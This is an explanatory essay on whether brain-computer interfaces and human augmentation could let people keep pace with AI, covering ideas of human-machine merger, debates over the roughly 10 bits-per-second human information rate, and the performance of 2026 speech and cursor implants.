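# Whether human augmentation and brain-computer interfaces could keep pace with machine intelligence

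## What merging with machines was meant to achieve

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or does both, without using muscles or sense organs. A reading device turns nerve cell activity into commands, for instance to move a cursor on a screen. A writing device stimulates nerve cells so that the wearer feels or perceives something. The uses so far are mostly medical. Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* (2019) listed Parkinson's disease, paralysis, and artificial limbs that people can move and even feel through their brains. Human augmentation covers any technical means of raising a person's mental abilities above their natural level, including implants, drugs and genetic methods. A paralysed man who moves a cursor with an implant has a BCI but is not augmented in this sense, because the device restores an ability he had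 lost.

Some technologists expect much more from such devices and hope that people who join their brains to AI need not lose out to it. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil has argued this for decades. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted a union of human and machine in which our intelligence becomes increasingly nonbiological and vastly more powerful. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he kept the forecast and said nanotechnology would achieve it by connecting the upper layers of the brain's cortex to computers in the cloud, making AI an extension of ourselves rather than a competitor.

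Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, reached a similar conclusion from a more pessimistic premise. He has long warned that AI could run out of control, and he presented the brain interface as the best defence. Neuralink would treat disease first, which would fund its work. Vice's *Elon Musk announces plan to merge human brains with AI* quotes him as saying at the company's 2019 presentation that even if AI turned out harmless, people without a brain interface would be "left behind".

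Investors still back the idea. In January 2026 Merge Labs, a BCI company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, announced $252 million in seed funding and the long-term aim of combining biological and artificial intelligence. According to Observer's *Sam Altman's Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk's Neuralink* (2026), the company expects the work to take decades. Oreskovic's *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (2026) reported in September that Kurzweil has become an adviser to Subsense, a startup that wants to reach the brain with nanoparticles, without surgery.

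### What people mean by merger

People use "merge" loosely. Altman wrote in 2017 that "the merge" had already started, referring to phones, social media and search engines. Musk made a similar claim that year at the World Government Summit in Dubai, where, Newsweek reported, he said that people are already cyborgs to some degree because of their apps. In that sense nearly everyone has merged, which leaves little to argue about. It helps to distinguish a hybrid from a merger. A hybrid is any working system made of a human part and a machine part, whether an implant or a screen joins them. A merger is a joining so close that brain and machine intelligence act as one mind or one agent. Someone with a phone is part of a hybrid, and whether an implant would turn that hybrid into a merger depends on what the implant does.

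Advocates have at least three kinds of merger in mind. The most modest is a faster link to a separate AI. The AI runs in a data centre, and the implant replaces the keyboard and screen for sending requests and receiving answers. Musk's argument is mostly about this kind, because he sees the problem as a slow connection, above all the slow rate at which people can get information out of their heads.

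Kurzweil imagines something stranger, a machine extension that becomes part of a person's own mind. He writes of adding layers to the neocortex, the outer sheet of the brain that handles language and abstract thought, with "virtual neurons" in the cloud. Part of the person's thinking would then run on a computer, with no need to ask an AI a question and wait for the answer.

The third kind of merger replaces the brain with software. Whole brain emulation, also called uploading, would reproduce a particular brain's workings closely enough for the software to think as that person does. Calling this a merger is a stretch, since no living brain remains to be joined to the machine. But it would give a human mind the speed and memory of a machine, which is also the aim of the other two kinds.

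Present devices are a long way from all of this. In January 2024, Noland Arbaugh, a quadriplegic man, became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant. It let him move a cursor by intending to, so that he could browse, send messages and play chess and video games. The journalist Ashlee Vance, who followed Arbaugh in *The Merge*, writes of AI fused into his brain. The implant is a very welcome link to a computer, but it adds nothing to his mind in Kurzweil's sense.

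### What keeping pace could mean

At the same Dubai summit Musk said that a high-bandwidth brain interface "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem", in the report of Fortune (2017). These are two separate problems, and his later worry about being left behind adds another. So "keeping pace with AI" can mean any of the following:

- equal ability: people, or people joined to machines, can do whatever machines alone can do, about as well and as fast;
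- continued usefulness: people still add something that makes a system work better than it would without them;
- retained control: people still decide what the machines do and can stop them.

A human-machine hybrid can leave the human in control even if it is less capable than a machine working alone. Suppose that the owner of a shipping line has an implant that connects her to an AI system, which plans the routes of ten thousand vessels. She cannot follow the planning, and because the system needs her approval for every large change, they work more slowly than a rival who lets the same software run alone. Yet she sets the firm's aims, can block any large change, and can order the ships to stop. She has control, provided that the system's reports of what its plans would do are truthful. It is less clear whether she is useful, which depends on whether her vetoes ever catch a mistake.

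If the implant instead wrote the system's conclusions into her head so that they felt like her own convictions, her decisions would be as fast and as good as the software's, but it would no longer be clear that they were hers. Success in one sense can therefore involve a loss in another, and a promise that a BCI will let humanity "keep up" means little unless the person making it specifies which sense they mean.

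### Doubts from 1960 and 1993

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist and computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider (1960) proposed that people and computers should depend on each other like the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree needs the insect to reproduce, and the insect needs the tree for food. Licklider had recorded his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think: looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. Comparing six experiments took hours of converting figures and then a few seconds of judgement. Computers could take over the preparation, while people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results. The prerequisites he listed included shared computers, better memory and better input and output equipment, but not surgery.

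Licklider added that symbiosis was "probably not the ultimate paradigm for complex technological systems". He thought machines might eventually outdo the brain in most of the functions people considered their own. Before that there would be "a fairly long interim" in which people and computers together made the main intellectual advances. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not be able to do much thinking of military significance until 1980, so Licklider allowed five years to develop the partnership and 15 years to use it. "The 15 may be 10 or 500", he wrote, and he expected those years to be the most creative in history. He expected people to set the goals "at least in the early years".

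The passage deserves limited weight, because Licklider said openly that he was conceding the distant future to machines to avoid an argument with AI enthusiasts, and he gave no argument for the concession. The Air Force group's date also proved far too early. The useful partnership between people and computers lasted well past 1980, which helps the optimists' case a little. Licklider's observation about some large control systems of his day has held up better. Engineers had tried to automate these systems fully and fallen short, so human operators stayed on mainly to do what nobody had managed to automate. He suggested calling such systems "humanly extended machines" and refused to call them symbiotic. Their operators keep their jobs only until engineers find a way to automate the remaining tasks.

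Thirty-three years later, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that greater-than-human intelligence could come from enhancing people as well as from AI. He expected it to arrive between 2005 and 2030. The human routes were computer networks combined with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He called the first two intelligence amplification and thought it very likely a much easier route than pure AI, because in humans evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He reasoned that building up from a working mind should be simpler than working out what a mind is and then constructing one.

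He thought direct links to the brain would be the difficult part of this programme. A slow link seemed feasible, and he reckoned that even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims. Tapping the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but engineers would need to understand the fine structure of vision and place a huge web of electrodes with great precision. Adding a fast connection to the brain's existing pathways was "vastly more intractable". He thought it might work if the electrodes were already in place while the embryo's brain was forming, and he proposed animal experiments to explore this, though the method would not help adults.

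Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification would be the safer path, but when he looked back over his own proposals, he could not say that it was. One early reader pointed out that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". Vinge also thought that a mind built from scratch might be gentler than an amplified human one, because millions of years of deadly competition have shaped human nature. His doubt differs from the one that dominates the dispute today, because he thought that amplified people could well reach superhuman ability and worried about what they would do with it.

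### The objection in outline

Later critics deny that amplified people would get that far in time, or that they would stay there. Their case has three premises:

1. Once the machine part does most of the thinking, a brain that stays as it was adds little to the whole.
2. Interfaces good enough to change this improve too late, after AI has already passed human ability.
3. Where firms, armies or states compete, they discard the human part, because a system without it runs faster or costs less.

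It is convenient to call these the share premise, the timing premise and the competition premise.

Both sides accept much of the share premise, that the brain would supply only a small part of a merged mind's capacity. Kurzweil expects the nonbiological parts of our minds to provide thousands of times more capacity than the biological parts by the time the connection works, which he places in the 2030s. If the machine part has 1,000 times the capacity of the brain, the brain supplies one part in 1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. He later describes minds extended many millions of times, which would put the brain's share below one in a million. Carl Shulman (2023) argues in *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'* that AI keeps improving while brains remain much the same, so a human-AI cyborg ends up as basically an AI system. An optimist can answer that capacity is a poor measure of importance, since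 a rudder is a small part of a ship and adds nothing to its speed but still steers it. For that reply to work, there must be some task that a tiny human part does well. Kurzweil's own answer is that the machine part belongs to the person too, so the person has grown, but this needs a theory of what makes a mind yours.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a halt to AI research, address the timing premise with a comparison to horses in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies their book. They argue that a cyborg horse could in principle outrun a racing car, but that nobody working with the technology of 1908 could have built one in time to compete with the Model T, even with a twenty-year head start. Shulman judged that the enhancements on offer would let people keep up with human-level AI for a few weeks or months at most.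 Both sources reject augmentation as a way to stay competitive, but see other uses for it. Yudkowsky and Soares favour it because smarter people might find a way out of the danger. Shulman thought that, if enough people had it early enough, it could help with alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend.

Vinge had already supplied most of the competition premise. He held that every advance in automation brings such an economic or military advantage that banning it only ensures that someone else achieves it first. He also thought that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would make it less able than an unrestricted one, and that competition would favour the dangerous model. The same argument applies to a human supervisor in place of the rules. It depends on the share premise, though, because a competitor would want to keep a person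 whose contribution outweighs his wages and the delay he causes.

These premises affect the three kinds of merger to different degrees. A faster link is most exposed to competition, because the AI works without the person and a rival that cuts the connection loses only what the person contributed. The link therefore has to carry something from the brain that the AI lacks, which means it must also overcome the share premise. Timing is less of a problem because screens and keyboards already provide a slow link, and the open question is how much people would gain from a faster one.

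An extension of the mind would first have to arrive in time to keep pace with machine intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that loading knowledge or skills into a brain faster than reading does would require connecting them correctly to the thoughts, beliefs and skills already there, and scientists are still far from decoding how brains store these. They add that partial discoveries about this format might help AI researchers before biologists could finish the work. Even if an extension did arrive in time, its owner could not easily remove the human part without wrecking the whole, a problem that a rival with no human part would not have.

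The share premise doesn't apply to replacing the brain with software, because no slow tissue is left to fall behind. Timing is again the obstacle. Shulman expected advanced AI to develop whole brain emulation quickly, in which case uploads would arrive after the AI they were supposed to keep up with. Uploads would also still face competition, though in a milder form, because a buyer may prefer software designed for the job to a copy of somebody's mind.

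How much each problem matters also depends on which sense of keeping pace is meant. The share premise, if true, nearly rules out continued usefulness but barely affects retained control, because the shipping owner contributes very little and still gives the orders. Competition threatens her control far more, since she directs nothing once the firm has removed her. Lateness rules out control only if people lose it before the devices arrive. In the harmless case Musk described, people could still merge after AI had pulled ahead and, in his phrase, "go along for the ride".

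## How much information can pass between a person and a machine

Musk's case for a brain interface rests on the claim that human output is too slow. In 2018 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Neuralink's long-term purpose was to fix this: "Because we have a bandwidth problem. You just can't communicate through your fingers." *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, by the Caltech biologists Zheng and Meister (2024), quotes the remark to dispute it.

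Musk's argument depends on people having fully formed thoughts faster than they can express them. An implant could then help them express more, but if typing already roughly keeps pace with thinking, it would give a healthy person little that a good keyboard doesn't. Finding out which is true requires measuring thinking and expression in the same unit.

### Counting bits

The unit of information is the bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Ten such answers pick out one possibility among 1,024. A person's information rate measures how much their output narrows down the possible outcomes of a task, in bits per second. As an example, Meister told The Transmitter that a typist could type about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, which comes to about 10 bits.

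A longer calculation gives the same answer. An advanced typist copying a manuscript manages 120 words a minute, or 2 words a second. At 5 characters a word and about 1 bit a character:

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

The last factor, 1 bit per character, is small because English is very predictable. Someone who has read the start of a sentence can often guess the next letter, and a letter that anyone could have guessed carries almost no information. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, each character would carry log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits, and computers commonly use 8 bits to store one. Zheng and Meister take this figure of 1 bit from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who estimated it in 1951. Typists also depend on the predictability of English, and slow down drastically when they have to copy random letters.

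In general, if a person may perform various actions *a* with probabilities *p(a)*, an observer's uncertainty about what comes next is the entropy

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Taken alone, this number depends on how finely the observer measures. If a keystroke at 91 milliseconds counts as a different action from one at 92, the entropy goes up, though nobody has communicated anything more. A definite task solves the problem, because only differences that affect the task count. The information rate then comes from

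I = H(A) − H(A|C)

where C is the context, including the manuscript, and H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains for an observer who knows it. For a typist who makes no mistakes the second term is zero. So the measure leaves out, on purpose, how hard the typist hits the keys, how she sits, and any thought that doesn't change the text. Most of the disagreement about the figure of 10 bits is about these omissions.

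### Ten bits a second

Psychologists began making such measurements soon after Shannon published his theory. In 1952 W. E. Hick timed people as they reacted to one of several lamps. Reaction time rose with the logarithm of the number of choices. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* points out that this implies a constant rate of information gain, however hard the choice. Paul Fitts then extended the method to hand movements.

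Zheng and Meister ran no experiments of their own. According to Neith, in *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, they combed through research papers, popular science articles and Guinness World Records for activities whose speed someone had measured, and converted the results into bits. These are most of the tasks they list:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
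| Reacting to one of several lamps | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at top rank | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Moving the hand rapidly between targets | 10–12 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising drawings of objects | 30–50 |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | 39 |

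Blindfolded Rubik's cube solving is the most relevant example for Musk's argument, because competitors memorise the cube before turning it, so taking in information can be timed separately from acting on it. A cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, or roughly 2⁶⁵, so memorising one means acquiring 65 bits. In a record solve of 12.78 seconds, the inspection took about 5.5 seconds, which gives 11.8 bits a second, and the blindfolded solution took the rest. Competitors generally split their time about equally between inspecting and turning. If hand speed were the main limit, turning would be expected to take nearly all the time.

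The cuber has to memorise the cube as well as see it, but the time spent holding it in memory doesn't seem to be what keeps the rate low. Card memorisers inspect a shuffled deck, wait until five minutes after first seeing it, and then recall the order. A deck has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, and the record inspection took 12.74 seconds. That rate is no lower than the cuber's, despite the much longer wait, though both tasks still involve memorising.

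The rates in the table differ by a factor of ten, so "10 bits a second" is best read as an order of magnitude. Some of the higher figures are also generous. The object recognition figure comes from an experiment in which people saw 16 drawings for half a second and most could name two of them. Picking two nouns from a vocabulary of a thousand takes 20 bits. Dividing that by the half second of looking gives 40 bits a second, but this leaves out the time people spent naming the drawings.

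The gap between what the senses can transmit and what a person uses to act is so large that a factor of ten hardly matters. Zheng and Meister estimate that a single cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits a second, so the 6 million cones of one eye could together transmit about 1.6 billion, roughly 100 million times what a person uses to act. Even one neuron in the cortex, firing a few times a second, carries about 10 bits a second, as much as the whole person puts out. Nobody knows why people put out so little. Zheng and Meister note that the senses work in parallel while deliberate thought seems to go one step at a time, but they don't claim to know what in the brain forces thought to work that way.

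"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" uses the term "the Musk illusion" for the feeling of having far more to say than speech can convey. A person could do any of about a thousand things in the next second, which makes it feel as if they could do them all at once. The paper predicts that Elon Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, however many electrodes connected them, so he might as well use a telephone.

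Common devices differ in how close they come to that rate. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports about 5 to 6 bits a second for an ordinary mouse and less than 0.5 for a BCI that needs no surgery. An ideal pointing device might therefore double the rate of a mouse, which would be a welcome improvement but far smaller than the one Musk has in mind.

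### What the critics count

Speech is the obvious challenge to the figure. Coupé and colleagues compared recordings in 17 languages and estimated that speech carries 39 bits a second, four times the rate of typing. Zheng and Meister reply that this estimate ignores much of the redundancy in language, so the true rate must be lower.

Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, took more of the redundancy into account when they measured conversation. They used a language model (an AI system trained to predict text) to estimate how surprising each word was in about 660,000 words of recorded English conversation, and combined this with the timing of the words to get 13.2 bits a second. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025), a paper on human and animal communication, attributes the 39 bits to the sounds of speech and the 13 to its words.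 A listener who knows the language and follows the conversation can guess much of what is coming, and so learns less from each sound.

Bergey and DeDeo treat their figure as an upper bound on the average rate, because gestures and surroundings also help listeners guess the words. They also warn that some seconds of talk carry far more information than others, so the rate can briefly exceed that average. A count based on words also leaves out what pitch and loudness add. For the words alone, though, speaking seems only a little faster than expert typing.

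Other critics also count unconscious signals. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei, quoted in the New York Times, says that including the signals the body uses to stand and walk would give a "vastly higher bit rate" (Zimmer, 2024). But he accepts the low figure for conscious tasks, which matters here because the signals that keep someone from falling over are not thoughts she would want to send to an AI.

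Matt Angle offers a number for the body. He is chief executive of Paradromics, which builds implants designed for high data rates, so he has a commercial interest in the answer. Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, takes 14 groups of joints, gives each only 10 possible positions, and records them 10 times a second:

14 × log₂ 10 × 10 ≈ 465 bits/s

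This is the data needed to describe a posture if every joint moves independently and can take any position from one moment to the next. Real bodies are more predictable. Angle uses the sum to show how much more the body can do than the mind decides, not to claim that people choose among postures at 465 bits a second. He largely accepts that decisions run at 10 to 50 bits a second.

It is harder to assess the objection that the brain takes in a great deal unconsciously, which the person can never report. Zheng and Meister reply with a well-known experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes and their visual cortex partly rewired itself. The kittens saw lines within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, and learning that restriction perfectly amounts to log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. This calculation covers only one kind of learning, and others may involve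 more. Meister told Neith that he knows of no case of someone learning or responding much faster than expected through unconscious processing, and that he would like to see proof of one.

The tasks may also be too simple. The behavioural economist Colin Camerer, also at Caltech, suggested to Neith that experiments struggle to show everything the deciding part of the brain can do, and that researchers should study much more complicated tasks that people become extraordinarily good at. However, some definitions give an even lower rate. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) estimated that cognitive control, the process of selecting and prioritising what to think about, handles only 3 to 4 bits a second. The estimate came from varying how uncertain the stimuli were and how long people saw them.

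The critics' own figures for conscious choices and words stay within tens of bits a second. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist whom Zheng and Meister thank in their paper, told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit. His "may" is important because all these figures describe people using their natural bodies.

### Why more electrodes may not mean more to say

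Companies that build implants often describe progress in terms of electrodes and data rates. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, argues that this runs together three different quantities. The July paper is a perspective, an argument from existing research, and reports no experiment of its own. Its three quantities are:

- interface capacity: how much neural signal the device can record or stimulate;
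- decodable neural states: how many different states of the brain a computer can tell apart in that signal;
- confirmed expression: what the person selects, recognises and is willing to send as their own.

Suppose an implant records 1,000 neurons in the cortex. At Zheng and Meister's estimate of 10 bits a second per neuron, the signal could carry up to 10,000 bits a second. Much of this will concern posture, mood, background sounds, or words that briefly came to mind. If the user is writing an email, she does so at 10 bits a second. Another 1,000 electrodes may help the computer make fewer mistakes about which word she means, and she may no longer have to correct it, but they don't give her twice as much to say.

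The animal tests at Paradromics show the same difference. In *AI is Not the Bottleneck in BCI*, Angle reports more than 200 bits a second from the auditory cortex of sheep. The sheep were not trying to communicate, so the figure is evidence only about how much information a computer can get from the part of the brain that handles sound.

Jiang worries in particular about improvements in decoding. A word may become active in the brain because the person is about to say it, is reading it silently, or is trying not to say it. A system that transmitted every active word would be fast, but it would reveal words the person did not intend to communicate. The better the decoder gets at detecting these words, the more of them the person has to approve or reject, which takes time.

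Prediction software that can finish a sentence after two words lets its user produce more words a minute, but it hardly raises the information rate, because the words it adds are mostly predictable. The same software also works with a keyboard, so its benefit isn't specific to brain-computer interfaces. Angle compares accepting such suggestions to choosing a greeting card instead of writing a note.

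High-capacity implants can still be useful. Angle points out that a speed camera needs a sharp image, even though the number plate it reads holds only a few dozen bits. Similarly, a computer may need a very rich recording to reliably tell which of a few options a person has chosen. Jiang agrees, and expects large early gains for people whose hands or voice no longer work, followed by smaller gains as forming and approving thoughts becomes the limit.

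Jiang argues from evolution that the brain itself wouldn't go much faster. Mammalian brains have grown several thousandfold in volume, yet their main rhythms have kept similar frequencies, perhaps because brains had to stay in time with muscles whose basic chemistry hardly changed. If so, evolution would not have favored brains that formed intentions far faster than bodies could carry them out. Jiang calls this an intuition, and some kinds of thought, such as planning or imagining, could still run faster than the body moves.

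### Putting information in

A merger would also have to carry information from machine to person, where the case for an implant is weaker because the eyes are already very fast. Yudkowsky and Soares remark in *If Anyone Builds It* that screens already send information from the internet straight into the brain. Zheng and Meister estimate that the optic nerve can carry up to about 100 million bits a second, while a reader takes in 28 to 45 bits a second. Speed readers can reach about 700 words a minute but understand less, so the limit must be how fast they can make sense of the page, since their eyes cover it in time.

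The speed of the connection is only a small part of the problem. A person who absorbed 10 bits a second for 100 years without sleeping would take in less than 4 gigabytes. A typical American home connection, which Zimmer puts at 262 million bits a second, could deliver that in about two minutes. The 10-bit figure is disputed, but even at 50 bits a second, the century's total would download in about ten minutes.

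The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the same argument in the second chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote that people are limited by how quickly the brain can extract meaning from data, which faster delivery doesn't improve. He argued that an implant couldn't simply write finished knowledge into memory instead, because brains share no common format for storing it. Two computers can open the same file because their programs follow the same rules for reading it. Each brain develops its own way of representing ideas as it grows up, so the pattern of activity that stands for Paris in one person's brain would probably mean nothing in another's.

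This makes copying knowledge between brains hard, but perhaps not impossible, since a machine could try to learn each person's code. Angle describes a Meta wristband that does something similar with muscle signals, reading electrical activity in the forearm. At first the software needed careful tuning for each wearer, but after Meta trained it on thousands of people, it worked straight away for new ones. However, forearms are very similar in form and function, while beliefs and memories probably aren't alike enough across people for the same approach to work. A device would also have to write beliefs and memories as well as read them.

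Jiang considers skills separately from factual knowledge. A pianist's ability depends partly on the fit between her brain and her own hands, including their strength, reach and sensory feedback. If an implant copied her patterns of brain activity into a beginner, the patterns would not fit the beginner's hands. Stimulation might speed up practice, for instance by giving better feedback on mistakes, but the beginner would still have to practise.

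The neurologist Mijail Serruya doubts that bandwidth has much to do with intelligence. In *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck*, he compares humans with bonobos, whose eyes, ears and hands carry about as much information as ours. He attributes the difference in intelligence to brain architecture, such as humans' more elaborate prefrontal cortex and language circuits, and argues that even a perfect Neuralink would not give a bonobo human intelligence.

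The bonobo comparison shows that good input and output are not enough to produce human thinking. A human brain might still gain from a better connection, because it has circuits the bonobo lacks that might make use of one. Serruya does want to augment the brain, by adding a second thinking system that develops alongside it over time. This is closer to Kurzweil's extra layers of cortex than to Musk's fast cable. If Serruya is right, it's the more promising of the two ideas, as well as the harder one to build.

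### What Angle wants the bandwidth for

Zheng and Meister note that after decades of work on eye implants, all the patients who received them remain legally blind. They argue that because people never extract more than about 10 bits a second from what they see, a device could instead describe the scene aloud, with no need for surgery. A paralysed woman could likewise avoid surgery by directing an exoskeleton, a powered frame that moves her limbs, with a few spoken commands, and software could work out the rest.

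Angle agrees that such devices are useful, and for now probably more useful than the alternative, but he denies that they replace what the person has lost. Telling a robot to play golf isn't the same as playing it, and people who want to see their children's faces again don't want a description, even if much of the detail they remember seeing was an illusion, as Zheng and Meister maintain.

Angle illustrates this with an imaginary carnival game. A screen shows a cat or a dog, and the player throws a basketball into the left hoop for a cat or the right hoop for a dog. Each picture requires a one-bit answer. But the player is also watching the screen, judging the distance, feeling the ball and correcting the throw, which is what makes the game fun. A blind and paralysed player with a camera and a robot could get the same score by saying "left" or "right", but Angle thinks hardly anyone would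 call that the same game.

He also objects to the idea that a machine could be connected only to the slow, deciding part of the brain. He argues that no single area makes the decisions, and that sensing and moving are probably part of conscious experience rather than just support for it. But he thinks there may be areas, somewhere between the raw signals of the eye and the final decision, where modest stimulation would feel like rich, detailed vision.

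His company takes a similar view. Paradromics' *The Case for High-Data-Rate BCIs* says that the argument against such implants depends on assuming that 10 bits a second captures everything. This matters to the business because, according to Angle's second post, investors often ask why they should pay for brain surgery when software might make up for weak signals. The commercial interest is a reason for caution, but his argument about sight and movement doesn't depend on any measurement by his company, and people do pay for glasses and better screens that don't speed up their decisions.

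This is a good argument for building the implants, but it gives little support to Musk's argument. The devices Angle describes would let people see, move and feel more, and perhaps control robots as if they were their own limbs. People would still make about as many choices per second as they do now, and Angle doesn't say otherwise. He even says that if only tasks mattered, current data rates would already be enough for people to live through robot bodies and a chat window.

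### Whether thought runs faster inside

Musk needs people to have a stream of usable thought that runs much faster than anything they say or do. Zheng and Meister think they can rule this out. They begin their paper with Twenty Questions, in which one player thinks of a thing and the other identifies it with 20 yes-or-no questions. The first player therefore picked one item out of about a million in a few seconds, which again comes to 10 bits a second or less. They add that people responding to two tasks at once regularly delay the second, and that even chess grandmasters consider moves one at a time.

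Twenty Questions, though, measures only the size of the answer. If the thinker considered fifty animals before settling on the otter, the game records that choice and none of the forty-nine rejected ones. The cube and card records have the same weakness, since they show only what a person managed to keep. Jiang concedes that all existing estimates come from behaviour produced through a natural body, and treats the speed of an inner stream as an open empirical question.

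To settle the question, researchers would need content that the person has in mind, that the computer can't guess, and that someone can check afterwards, such as the order of a shuffled deck of cards. A volunteer with an implant would memorise the order at her own pace. Later, with nothing to look at, she would run through the deck in her head as fast as she could while the computer named the cards from her brain activity alone. At 10 bits a second, the deck would take about 23 seconds. If the computer could name all 52 cards correctly in a little over two seconds, her inner rate would be about 100 bits a second, which would confirm the surplus Musk claims.

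The test needs a safeguard, because fast brain activity isn't necessarily thought that a person can use. The experimenters could ask her at the last moment to skip the hearts or go backwards. If the decoded cards followed the instruction at the same speed, that would be strong evidence that she was directing the stream. Original writing is harder to check, because a language model can turn a few decoded hints into fluent sentences that the writer is tempted to accept. Researchers would have to mix in false sentences of equal quality and see whether she rejects them.

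Failure would be less conclusive, since the electrodes might be in the wrong place. But if decoders that worked well at a normal pace kept failing across many volunteers and several brain areas when people tried to think faster, the surplus would start to look like an illusion, as Zheng and Meister believe it is.

Meister and the neuroscientist Ueli Rutishauser are planning an experiment that would partly test Musk's assumption. According to Neith, they will record single neurons in the frontal cortex of epilepsy patients, who already have electrodes there to monitor their seizures, while the patients drive a simulated car or do something similarly complex. This should show what those neurons do when people make decisions close to their top speed. To test the assumption fully, the researchers would also have to find out whether the patients can use any of that activity faster than they can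 steer or speak.

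## What brain implants can do in 2026

Until Meister and Rutishauser have results, the best evidence on what an implant can do comes from people who control a computer with one. Nearly all of them are paralysed, and their implants read activity in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that plans and controls movement. Brad Smith has ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, and he moves his cursor by thinking about moving his tongue and jaw. He first tried thinking about moving his arms and hands, but that worked less well. In ALS News Today's *1st ALS patient to get Neuralink brain implant finds new voice*, he explains that the device doesn't read his deepest thoughts but "just reads how I want to move".

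### From neuron to word

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes one system in enough detail to trace a signal from start to finish. Its only user is a man with ALS whose speech strangers can't understand. In 2023 surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. Each electrode is 1.5 millimetres long and picks up the electrical pulses, or spikes, of neurons close to its tip. By far the most information is lost at this step, because the 256 electrodes can reach only a tiny fraction of the cortex's about 16 billion neurons.

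The equipment measures the voltage at each electrode 30,000 times a second, or about 7.7 million measurements a second in all. To detect spikes, software counts how often the voltage passes a threshold, set at 4.5 times the electrode's usual level. It also measures the strength of the signal in the band of frequencies where spikes occur. Every 20 milliseconds, the software produces these two numbers for each electrode, or 25,600 numbers a second in all. It discards the exact shape of each spike, which might have shown which of several neighbouring neurons fired.

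A decoder, in this case a neural network trained on the man's own recordings, uses those numbers to estimate, every 80 milliseconds, the probability that he is trying to make each of 39 English speech sounds or is silent. Language models then pick the most likely sequence of words from a vocabulary of 125,000, and the words appear on a screen. He averages 56 words a minute. That is just under 5 bits a second, using the same assumptions of 5 characters a word and 1 bit a character that gave 10 bits a second for an expert typist.

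Much of the information loss is deliberate, since the man wants words rather than a list of spikes. Losing information about which word he meant is harmful. Electrical noise hides some spikes. The electrodes also shift slightly against the surrounding cells, which can make the decoder less accurate, so implants of this kind have typically needed recalibration within hours. Card and colleagues dealt with this by having the software retrain itself in the background as he talked. The language models fill some of the remaining gaps with plausible words, which may be wrong. The man rated "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as only mostly correct.

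### Neuralink's cursor record

A cursor decoder outputs a direction, a speed and a click instead of speech sounds. Researchers test it by showing the user a grid of squares and asking them to click the one that lights up. A 14 by 14 grid has 196 squares, so a correct click conveys log₂ 196, or about 7.6 bits. The man in the speech study also used his implant to control a cursor and reached 2.9 bits a second, or roughly one correct click every 2.6 seconds.

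Neuralink's participants are much faster. The company's wireless implant has about 1,000 electrodes on flexible threads, which a surgical robot inserts into the cortex. On 28 January 2026 Neuralink announced that it had 21 participants. Human Progress, quoting Reuters, gives the number the previous September as 12. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports the company's performance figures from the same announcement. Able-bodied people manage 8 to 10 bits a second with a mouse, by Neuralink's measure, and a participant named Nick passed 10 within his first week. Other participants typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements that stood for letters.

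Forty words a minute is about 3.3 bits a second on the typist's scale, a third of what Nick achieved with a cursor. In the cursor task the lit square is random, so each click counts in full, but people can guess many of the letters in an English sentence, so each letter counts for less. Comparisons between bit rates therefore mean little unless the task is the same. Neuralink's figure for an ordinary mouse, for example, is 8 to 10 bits a second, well above the 5 to 6 in the Brainfingers comparison.

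In October 2026 Neuralink reported a new cursor record of 11.32 bits a second in a post on what it had learned from 50,000 hours of its participants' brain recordings. The recordings amount to more than 5.7 years of continuous brain activity (Łysoń, 2026, *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki*), and most were not labelled with what the person was trying to do. The company trained a model to find regular patterns in them so that the decoder would receive a steadier signal. Some users who had spent ten minutes a day on calibration now spend ten minutes a week. Neuralink says the record exceeds the performance of most able-bodied people, but the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat (2026) notes that nobody has checked this comparison independently.

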